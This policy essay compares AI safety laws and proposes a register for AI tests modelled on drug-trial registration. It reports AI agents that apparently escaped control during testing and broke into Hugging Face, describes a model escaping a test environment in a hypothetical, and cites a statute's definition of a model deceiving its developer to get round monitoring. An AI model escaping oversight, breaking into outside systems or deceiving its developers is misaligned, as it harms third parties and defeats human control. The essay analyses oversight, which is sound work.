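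The Hugging Face break-in in July made it harder for OpenAI to repeat its argument for its newer models. One of the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol, had a High rating for cybersecurity, and the agents reportedly operated independently for days. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, asked where the safeguards were now. OpenAI could still argue that a safety test is not a "large-scale internal deployment", although hundreds of agents took part in the attack.

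Several experts also told Nolan that the break-in seemed to meet the framework's definition of Critical, which would have required OpenAI to halt further development. Johnston agreed but conceded that the definition was open to dispute, because it refers to previously unknown flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws used in July might not qualify. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's questions about this. Such disputes give developers a reason to write vague frameworks, since it is harder to prove in court that a developer has violated a vague threshold.

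### Incidents that SB 53 does not cover

SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell a suitable authority within 24 hours. Most kinds of incident the statute lists involve death, injury or a catastrophe. The other kind is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, which counts only if the deception materially increases catastrophic risk and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

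The Hugging Face break-in fell outside these rules, according to a Politico report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*, but OpenAI disclosed it anyway. In August the company asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI had opposed the 2024 bill and did not support SB 53 until Newsom had signed it. An expert quoted by Fortune (2026) suggested that stricter rules might also help OpenAI by hindering competitors. That may be part of its motive, but the law does have this gap. OpenAI made the request near the end of California's legislative session, so lawmakers had little time to act on it.

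California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, therefore had reason to use laws other than SB 53. He opened a formal investigation and served OpenAI with a subpoena at the end of September, as part of a broader inquiry (California Department of Justice, *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). He sued on 16 November, with one claim for public nuisance and one under the state's Unfair Competition Law, which covers unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. His office called the break-in "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI had tested dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026).

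Under these older laws, Bonta doesn't need to prove a risk of fifty deaths or a breach of a particular clause in OpenAI's framework. He can also challenge the company's general promises about safety, which he calls deceptive, and ask a judge to order changes in how it tests models. But the judge will have to decide what counts as unfair testing without a detailed standard.

The fines sought in the suit would be small unless the court counted many violations. International Business Times UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026) reports that the state wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted only the 80 known incidents against each of the two named defendants, the total would be $400,000. The state also wants OpenAI to give up any profits it made through the alleged misconduct, which could cost the company much more.

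OpenAI itself told the attorney general's office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. A company that kept worse records would have had fewer incidents to report. The court could reduce that problem by treating prompt disclosure as a reason to lower the penalty.

According to the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), OpenAI's spokesperson replied that the state was singling the company out over a problem that every major AI laboratory had identified. He pointed to technical reports the company had published and safeguards it had strengthened. In the same month, four advocacy groups drew up a complaint against five developers, arguing that the companies have "no realistic plan" to prevent harm (Irreplaceable Education Fund, *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition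 Law*, 2026). Private groups cannot sue for penalties under SB 53, so these four too relied on the Unfair Competition Law.

### Rewriting the plan before following it

A developer can comply with SB 53 by changing its framework to fit its model. If it makes a material change, it has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. It doesn't need anyone's approval, even if the new version is weaker.

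Suppose a developer's framework forbids the release of any model that scores above 60% on a test of its ability to help with biological weapons, and its new model scores 70%. On 1 March the developer raises the limit to 80%. It releases the model on 3 March and publishes the new limit, with a reason, on 31 March. The company has followed the framework that applied on the day of release, but for four weeks after the release the public may have been reading the old version. The company would have to summarise the test's result at launch, and it could not claim to be following the old limit. The attorney general could sue if the stated reason for the change was false, but would have little basis to sue if it was merely unconvincing.

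The justification still has some value. In 2025, OpenAI left its change on fine-tuning out of its list of revisions. A company that did this now with a material change would be taking a legal risk.

Anthropic kept its detailed promises out of the legally binding document. Just before SB 53 took effect, it published a Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law, separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy. According to modelrepublic, this framework defines levels of risk but does not tie binding safeguards to them. If so, Anthropic did not weaken any commitment that California could enforce when it withdrew its pause pledge in February 2026. SB 53 allows companies to put only the promises they are surest to keep in the binding document, and the threat of fines for breaking those promises gives them good reason to do so.

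Google's upgrade of its Deep Think reasoning mode that month raises a similar question about which releases need a report. The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro scored 31.1%. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro still applied, then added that further tests had confirmed the upgrade was safe. A week later it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, which led the group to suspect that Deep Think had been running on the new model all along. SB 53 requires a report for a "substantially modified" model, but each developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

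Stricter rules could also make companies test less honestly. Holden Karnofsky said that Anthropic's original policy created "an enormous amount of pressure" to declare that models lacked dangerous capabilities, because the alternative was a costly slowdown. He did not think Anthropic had made unreasonable judgements as a result. But that pressure would increase if a law made every threshold binding and left the company to run the tests. Someone independent therefore needs to check the results if thresholds are to be enforceable.

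The policy writer Dean Ball sees the flexibility of SB 53 as a strength, because the technology changes too quickly for lawmakers to write good technical standards. The Midas Project partly agrees and points to accounting, where an expert nonprofit writes the rules and a federal regulator oversees the nonprofit. A similar system for AI could update its tests without waiting for a new statute, and developers could not lower a threshold just because a model had crossed it.

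### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act resembles SB 53. The European Union's AI Act gives a regulator more power to examine the models themselves. The table compares these laws with two voluntary arrangements that the White House made in 2026.

| Measure | Main duty | Who checks | Maximum penalty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a framework, and report test results at release | The attorney general, through the courts | $1 million per violation | January 2026 |
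| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours | A new state office and the attorney general | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones | January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Evaluate the most capable models and reduce their risks | The European Commission, which can test models | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025, fines from August 2026 |
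| White House order | None, but companies may submit models before release | Federal agencies, in confidence | None | June 2026 |
| White House accord | None in law, but companies promise strong internal controls | The companies and the assessors they work with | None | September 2026 |

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the AI Act. Those that sign its safety chapter agree to write a framework, assess their models against it and send reports to the Commission's AI Office. In August 2025, while California was still debating SB 53, OpenAI (2025) said it intended to sign the code and urged the state not to duplicate such rules. Using a single set of tests for both governments would save work, but the two systems differ in what happens after a company submits its report.

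Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to examine a model directly if the documents it requested are not enough to judge whether the developer complies, or if it is investigating a serious risk. It can appoint independent experts and require access to the model. These powers could protect the early stages of testing, which SB 53 mostly leaves to the developer. If a company dropped an awkward test or put little effort into elicitation, the Commission's experts could run the test again with better methods. The Commission can also require a company to restrict a model or withdraw it from the market.

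Fines under the AI Act are large enough to affect a release decision. A developer with $20 billion in annual turnover could face a fine of $600 million, compared with $1 million for a single violation in California. But to enforce the Act, the Commission needs skilled testers and a reason to look at a particular model, and most of the reports it receives are not public. The Act also applies mainly to models on the European market, so the Commission has less power over unreleased ones, such as the model responsible for most of the attack on Hugging Face.

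New York's law will give companies 72 hours to report an incident, compared with the usual 15 days in California. Faster reporting matters if a model has broken into other organisations that haven't noticed. But a short deadline will achieve little unless the definition of an incident covers the harm, as the Hugging Face case showed in California.

Illinois passed SB 315, which will require annual independent audits from 2028. An auditor could check whether a company followed its framework. None of the four evaluators working with OpenAI in late 2026 had agreed to do that. An auditor with access to internal records might also find a test that the company had run but left out of its system card. An annual audit will often come after the launch it concerns, but managers who expect one have a reason to keep honest records.

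An audit can confirm that a company followed its framework even if the framework is weak. The Midas Project argues that Anthropic would probably pass an audit against its compliance framework because the company designed the document to be easy to pass. A company may also choose an unqualified or friendly auditor. California's public registry of auditors could help by making them easier to compare, but a registry alone does not oblige a developer to hire anyone on it.

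OpenAI supported the New York and Illinois laws, both of which have stronger requirements than SB 53. Its support makes it harder for other large developers to argue that such requirements are unworkable.

### The voluntary federal route

President Trump signed an order in June 2026 that asks companies to give the federal government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. He had called off an earlier signing because he did not want the government to slow innovation. Officials finished the framework for testing the models by early August but still had not published it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

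Thirty days is more time than some of OpenAI's testers had in 2025, and government experts may find dangers that a developer missed. OpenAI submitted Astra, and Sam Altman called the process "productive". But neither the government nor the companies have to publish the results or disclose which companies took part. If the reviewers had found a serious fault in Astra and OpenAI had released it anyway, the public might never have known. The Center for Democracy and Technology, a civil-liberties group, asked the White House to publish the framework.

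There are good reasons to keep some findings secret, especially those that would help an attacker, but reviewers can publish the standards for passing without revealing such findings. For example, if they measure how far a model can get through a simulated attack, they can publish the level that worries them without publishing the attack. While the standards are secret, outsiders cannot tell whether the government applies the same ones to every company.

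On 29 September, leaders of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and SpaceX, which now includes xAI, signed an accord with Trump. CBS News' *California attorney general subpoenas OpenAI over incidents involving its AI models* describes it as a voluntary "statement of principles" that commits them to "robust internal controls". The accord may have had some effect, since OpenAI presented its November agreements with outside evaluators as support for it. But a company that ignored it would face no fine, a weakness it shares with the White House commitments of 2023.

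The Trump administration has also tried to stop states from making their own AI rules. In March 2026 it recommended that Congress override state AI laws, but it proposed no federal requirement for safety frameworks or independent checks. If Congress had followed that advice, developers would no longer have been legally required to publish frameworks and test results.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

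Anthropic privately circulated a draft federal bill that would also override many state laws. Wiblin calculates in his commentary that it would cancel most of the main AI safety laws in California, Illinois and New York. States could no longer require developers to publish plans, report incidents or undergo independent evaluations. Illinois's audit requirement might therefore end before the first audit took place.

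The draft would let the federal government halt the training of a dangerous model, but the power would be difficult to use. The commerce secretary would have to personally approve a detailed case and take it to one federal court in Washington. The government would need to show an imminent risk, explain how and when the model could cause a catastrophe, and prove that no milder measure would work. The judge would not have to defer to the government's experts. An order would expire after 45 days, so the government would have to prove its case about four times to keep a model on hold for six months.

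The draft requires a "present or impending" danger, so Wiblin doubts that even a credible 10% chance of human extinction in the following year would clearly qualify. Bad results from safety tests often similarly show that a model could do something terrible in some circumstances, without showing when it will.

Anthropic also listed the power to halt a model among the powers states would lose. But the leaked text does not connect this item to the clause that overrides state law, so states would keep the power if Congress passed the draft as written. Wiblin reasonably suspects a drafting mistake, since the item would otherwise have no purpose.

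Wiblin sees why Anthropic would want to limit federal discretion, given its disputes with the Trump administration. An official could use a broad power to punish a company for political reasons while ignoring dangerous work elsewhere. That fear supports tight limits on federal stop orders, but it doesn't explain why states should lose the power to demand test results. Companies might prefer one national set of reporting rules to several different ones, which is a fair reason to replace the state duties with equally strong federal duties. Wiblin suggests letting state attorneys general apply to the Washington court too, so that a halt would not depend on one member of the president's cabinet.

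After the criticism, Anthropic's head of federal affairs published a long defence of the draft. Dario Amodei conceded the company could have handled the matter better, but attributed the problem to communication. Anthropic promised to rewrite the part about state laws. By Wiblin's account, the changes it had described so far would let states set standards for evaluators and make rules on whether developers have a "kill switch" for their models. States still could not halt a model's training or release. The changes would also not clearly restore California's power to make a developer publish its test results and follow its own framework.

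## What drug-trial registration shows about hidden results

California's SB 53 requires large AI developers to summarise their test results when they release a model, but not to list the tests before running them. Drug companies in the United States have long had to give a regulator a list of their trials before running them. Researchers have used these lists to measure how many unfavourable results went missing and to see whether later rules helped.

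### Seventy-four antidepressant trials

A company that wants to sell a new drug in the US needs approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). It must register with the FDA every trial it intends to use in its application and state in advance exactly how it will collect and analyse the data. After the trial, it must report the results of the analysis it planned and give the FDA the raw data, which the agency's statisticians reanalyse. This prevents the company from showing the regulator only its best results. But the company could still keep a trial with unfavourable results out of the medical journals, where doctors read about drugs.

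*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records on 12 approved antidepressants with the journal articles about the same trials.

| FDA's judgement | Trials | Published in line with that judgement | Published as positive despite it | Not published |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | 0 | 1 |
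| Negative or questionable | 36 | 3 | 11 | 22 |

Journal articles presented 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) as positive, while the FDA counted 38 of all 74 trials (51%) as positive. All 12 drugs did beat a placebo when the researchers combined each drug's trials, but the journals made the average benefit look about a third larger than it was.

The articles on the 11 trials in the fourth column most resemble a misleading system card. In each trial, the drug failed on the outcome the company had named in advance, but the article gave most prominence to a different, positive result. Nine of the articles left out the failed outcome. *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, a later analysis of 105 depression trials, points out that nobody could have detected this from the articles alone. It also found a milder version of the problem in five articles,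 which reported a negative result but concluded in the abstract that the treatment worked.

The comparison was possible only because the FDA held both the full list of trials and the original plans. Without the list, the researchers would not have known about the 23 unpublished trials, and statistical methods for guessing at missing trials are unreliable. Even so, they needed help to get the records for the eight older drugs, relying on paper copies that colleagues had obtained under the Freedom of Information Act. People who count AI companies' system cards have the equivalent of the journal articles, but not of the FDA's records.

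Turner and colleagues could not tell whether companies had failed to submit the missing results or journals had rejected them. They also excluded articles that covered several trials at once, so they probably counted as unpublished a few trials whose results had appeared in print. Neither problem explains why almost every positive trial was published and most of the others were not.

### Results after registration began

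In 2000 the US opened ClinicalTrials.gov, a public register of trials. Researchers who use it must state their main outcome, which makes it harder to switch to a better-looking one later. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, funded by the US government's heart institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. Only 2 of the 25 published from 2000 onwards did. Researchers had registered all of the later trials before publication, but none of the earlier ones.

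The best evidence that registration mattered is that 12 of the 25 later trials found a significant benefit on some heart-related measure that was not the main outcome. If researchers had been free to present that measure as the main outcome, they could have claimed success in about half of the later trials, close to the 57% in the earlier period.

But Kaplan and Irvin say they cannot show that registration caused the change, because other things that changed around 2000 could also explain it. Ordinary heart care improved, so a new treatment had less room to improve on it. The heart institute also became directly involved in nearly 80% of the trials, whereas outside researchers had initiated most of the earlier ones. They could rule out one other explanation, that later trials compared drugs with tougher alternatives, because the share of trials using a placebo barely changed.

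The later trials are also a weaker test of registering in advance than the headline figures suggest. According to the start years listed in the paper, 18 of the 25 had received their first funding before the register opened, so many of their organisers had probably chosen their outcomes before they could register them. Registration may still have stopped them from changing those outcomes later.

Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022) repeated their antidepressant study for four drugs approved between 2008 and 2013. They found that journals had accurately reported 7 of the 15 negative trials, or 47%. Companies left six others unpublished and combined the remaining two in an article that made them look positive. For the older drugs, the researchers put the share reported accurately at 11%, though the counts in the 2008 paper give 8%.

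The follow-up also lists each trial's public registration number, if it had one. Of the eight negative trials with a number, six were published accurately and the other two were the misleading pair. Of the seven negative trials without a number, only one was published at all. This would fit with registration making bad results harder to hide, but the sample is tiny, and five of the six unpublished trials tested one drug, vilazodone. Turner and colleagues think the new rules probably played a major part in the improvement, but accept that lawsuits and bad publicity might have caused it anyway.

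### A reporting law with little enforcement

A 2007 law requires sponsors, the organisations responsible for trials, to post the results of most US-regulated trials on ClinicalTrials.gov within a year of finishing, whether the results are good or bad. Clearer rules, with fines of up to $10,000 a day, took effect in January 2017, and the first results under them were due a year later.

In *Compliance with legal requirement to report clinical trial results on ClinicalTrials.gov*, DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre (2020) checked all 4,209 trials due to report by September 2019. Sponsors had submitted results for 2,686 of the trials (64%) and met the deadline for 1,722 (41%). Compliance had stopped improving in July 2018. The researchers blamed weak enforcement. The University of Oxford (2020) said in its announcement of the study that the government could have collected more than $4 billion in fines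 but, to the researchers' knowledge, had not collected any.

Weak enforcement may explain why the overall figure was low, but not why sponsors differed, since none of them was being fined. Companies reported 50% of their trials on time, against 31% for the US government's own trials. The sponsors with the most trials reported 66% on time, against 21% for those with very few. Much of the lateness therefore probably came from inexperience or a lack of staff, which would be a weaker excuse for an AI company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

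A missing register entry also does not prove that anyone hid the result. *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities* followed 1,091 trials completed between 2014 and 2017. Only 46% had results in the register, but researchers had reported results for 81% somewhere, usually in a journal, within five years.

Newer figures suggest that the problem persists. The FDA (2026) announced in April that 29.6% of the studies very likely to fall under the law had no results in the register. The share was 36% in 2019, but the two analyses selected trials differently, so they do not establish a trend. The FDA had sent reminders to more than 2,200 companies and researchers. Its commissioner at the time, Marty Makary, said they should publish results "regardless of the data's influence on the company's share price".

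National Law Review's *Clinical Trial Transparency Enforcement* (2026) explains that the reminders asked for voluntary compliance and were not formal notices. Before it can fine anyone, the FDA normally sends a preliminary notice, reviews the case again and then issues a notice of noncompliance. An undated paper by the campaign group UAEM counted only five notices of noncompliance and no fines, but found that the notices usually got the results published. This is good evidence that modest enforcement would help. Russo's *FDA issues noncompliance letters to 2 biotechs over lack of trial data* (2026) reports that the FDA sent letters to two more companies, Duchesnay and Addex, in October.

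Medical journals had more success with a simpler penalty. In 2004 a group of leading editors announced that they would publish only trials registered in advance, and the next year the registration rate rose by 73% in five months. Researchers wanted to be published, and journals could reject an unregistered trial straight away, without a regulator having to build a case. However, many journals later published unregistered trials, so this penalty also depended on enforcement.

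### A register entry for an AI test

AI developers have tried parts of this system. OpenAI's 2025 framework calls for deciding in advance which automated test scores suggest that a model has reached a threshold, and its rules for outside assessors call for an agreed scope. Anthropic's original policy relied on tests specified in advance, an approach the company dropped in October 2024. None of these arrangements gives outsiders a full list of planned tests to compare with the published ones.

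Turner and colleagues recommend a stricter method for medicine called Registered Reports, which more than 300 journals in various fields offer. A journal reviews the plan for a study and provisionally decides whether to publish it before the researchers have any results. For AI, an outside evaluator could review a developer's test plan in the same way, and a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute could keep the register. The table shows a possible register entry for the invented developer with forty simulated break-ins.

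| Part of the entry | What the developer registers |
|---|---|
| Model version | The version it intends to release, with a repeat if training continues after the test |
| Tests | All forty break-ins, once with refusal training switched off and once with it on |
| Threshold | Twenty break-ins completed with refusals off, which triggers extra safeguards before release |
| Effort | Ten attempts per break-in, standard hacking tools and three weeks of work by specialists |
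| Publication date | Launch day, or 90 days after the test if the company does not launch the model |
| Permitted reasons to stop | The model reaches a real system, or an outside reviewer confirms that an exercise is faulty |

This entry would expose most of the ways the developer could avoid publishing its score of thirty. If it replaced the break-ins with a quiz, the register would show forty exercises with no result. If it allowed only one attempt per exercise and got seventeen, readers could see that it had promised ten attempts. It could not publish only the three break-ins completed with refusals on, because the entry requires both counts. And if it raised the threshold to thirty-five after seeing the score, readers could tell from the date of the change.

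The rule on stopping a test early needs the most care. Suppose the model gets out of the test environment on the third day, after completing twelve break-ins. The developer should stop the test, as Anthropic did when it found that its models had reached real systems. It should then record the twelve break-ins and why it stopped, and set a date to restart. Otherwise a company could use any small accident to end a test that was going badly for it.

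A register would not stop the developer from planning an easy test, or from publishing the thirty and launching anyway. It would also be easier to cheat than a drug register. A drug trial needs patients and doctors and often takes years, so a company would struggle to run one in secret. An AI developer can run automated tests overnight and register only those the model passes. To prevent this, developers would have to register their plans before training ends, and someone would have to compare the register with their computing records. The annual audits that Illinois will require from 2028 could include this check.

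The FDA gets a full list of trials because companies cannot sell a drug without its approval. AI developers in the US need no such approval, so they would need another reason to register their tests. Large customers and government departments could follow the journal editors' example and refuse to buy a model unless its developer had registered the tests in advance.

### Differences between drugs and AI models

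A drug stays the same throughout its trial, but developers keep training a model while they test it. A plan that covers one version may be of little use for the next, and testing every version makes false alarms more likely. If a test wrongly flags a safe version 5% of the time and the developer tests ten safe versions, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 40% (1 − 0.95¹⁰), assuming that the errors are independent. The developer would then have good reason to doubt a single bad score, but could also use that reason as an excuse to retest until it got a good one. The registry entry should therefore name the version whose test results will decide the release and require the developer to publish any earlier alarms with an explanation.

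Some AI results are also dangerous to publish. A detailed account of how a model helped design a biological weapon could serve as instructions, whereas a report that a drug failed to treat depression carries no such risk. The public entry could give only the type of danger, the date and whether the model reached the threshold, while the company sent the full record to the body that keeps the register. The public would have to trust that body, but would at least know that a test had taken place and when its result was due.

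Publishing a safety test's questions in advance can spoil the test, because a developer may train its next model on them, perhaps by accident. Drug trials don't have this problem, since patients can read a trial's plan without affecting how well the drug works. AI developers could keep the questions secret and register a digital fingerprint of them, a short code calculated from the file. Altering the file would change the code, so an auditor could later confirm that the developer had used the original questions.

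Medicine's reporting deadlines are far too long for AI. The median trial in the 2020 study took 424 days to report, while OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra 75 days after GPT-6 Astra. A result that arrived after a year would describe a model that most customers had stopped using, so the sample entry sets launch day as the deadline.

AI tests also go out of date within months, which makes a fixed plan risky. A rule that allowed only registered tests would have discouraged OpenAI from building a new test when it suspected that GPT-6 Astra had seen some of ExploitBench's answers. Medical researchers may report unplanned results as long as they also report the main outcome they registered. AI developers could follow the same rule by publishing the old score next to the new one and marking the test they added later.
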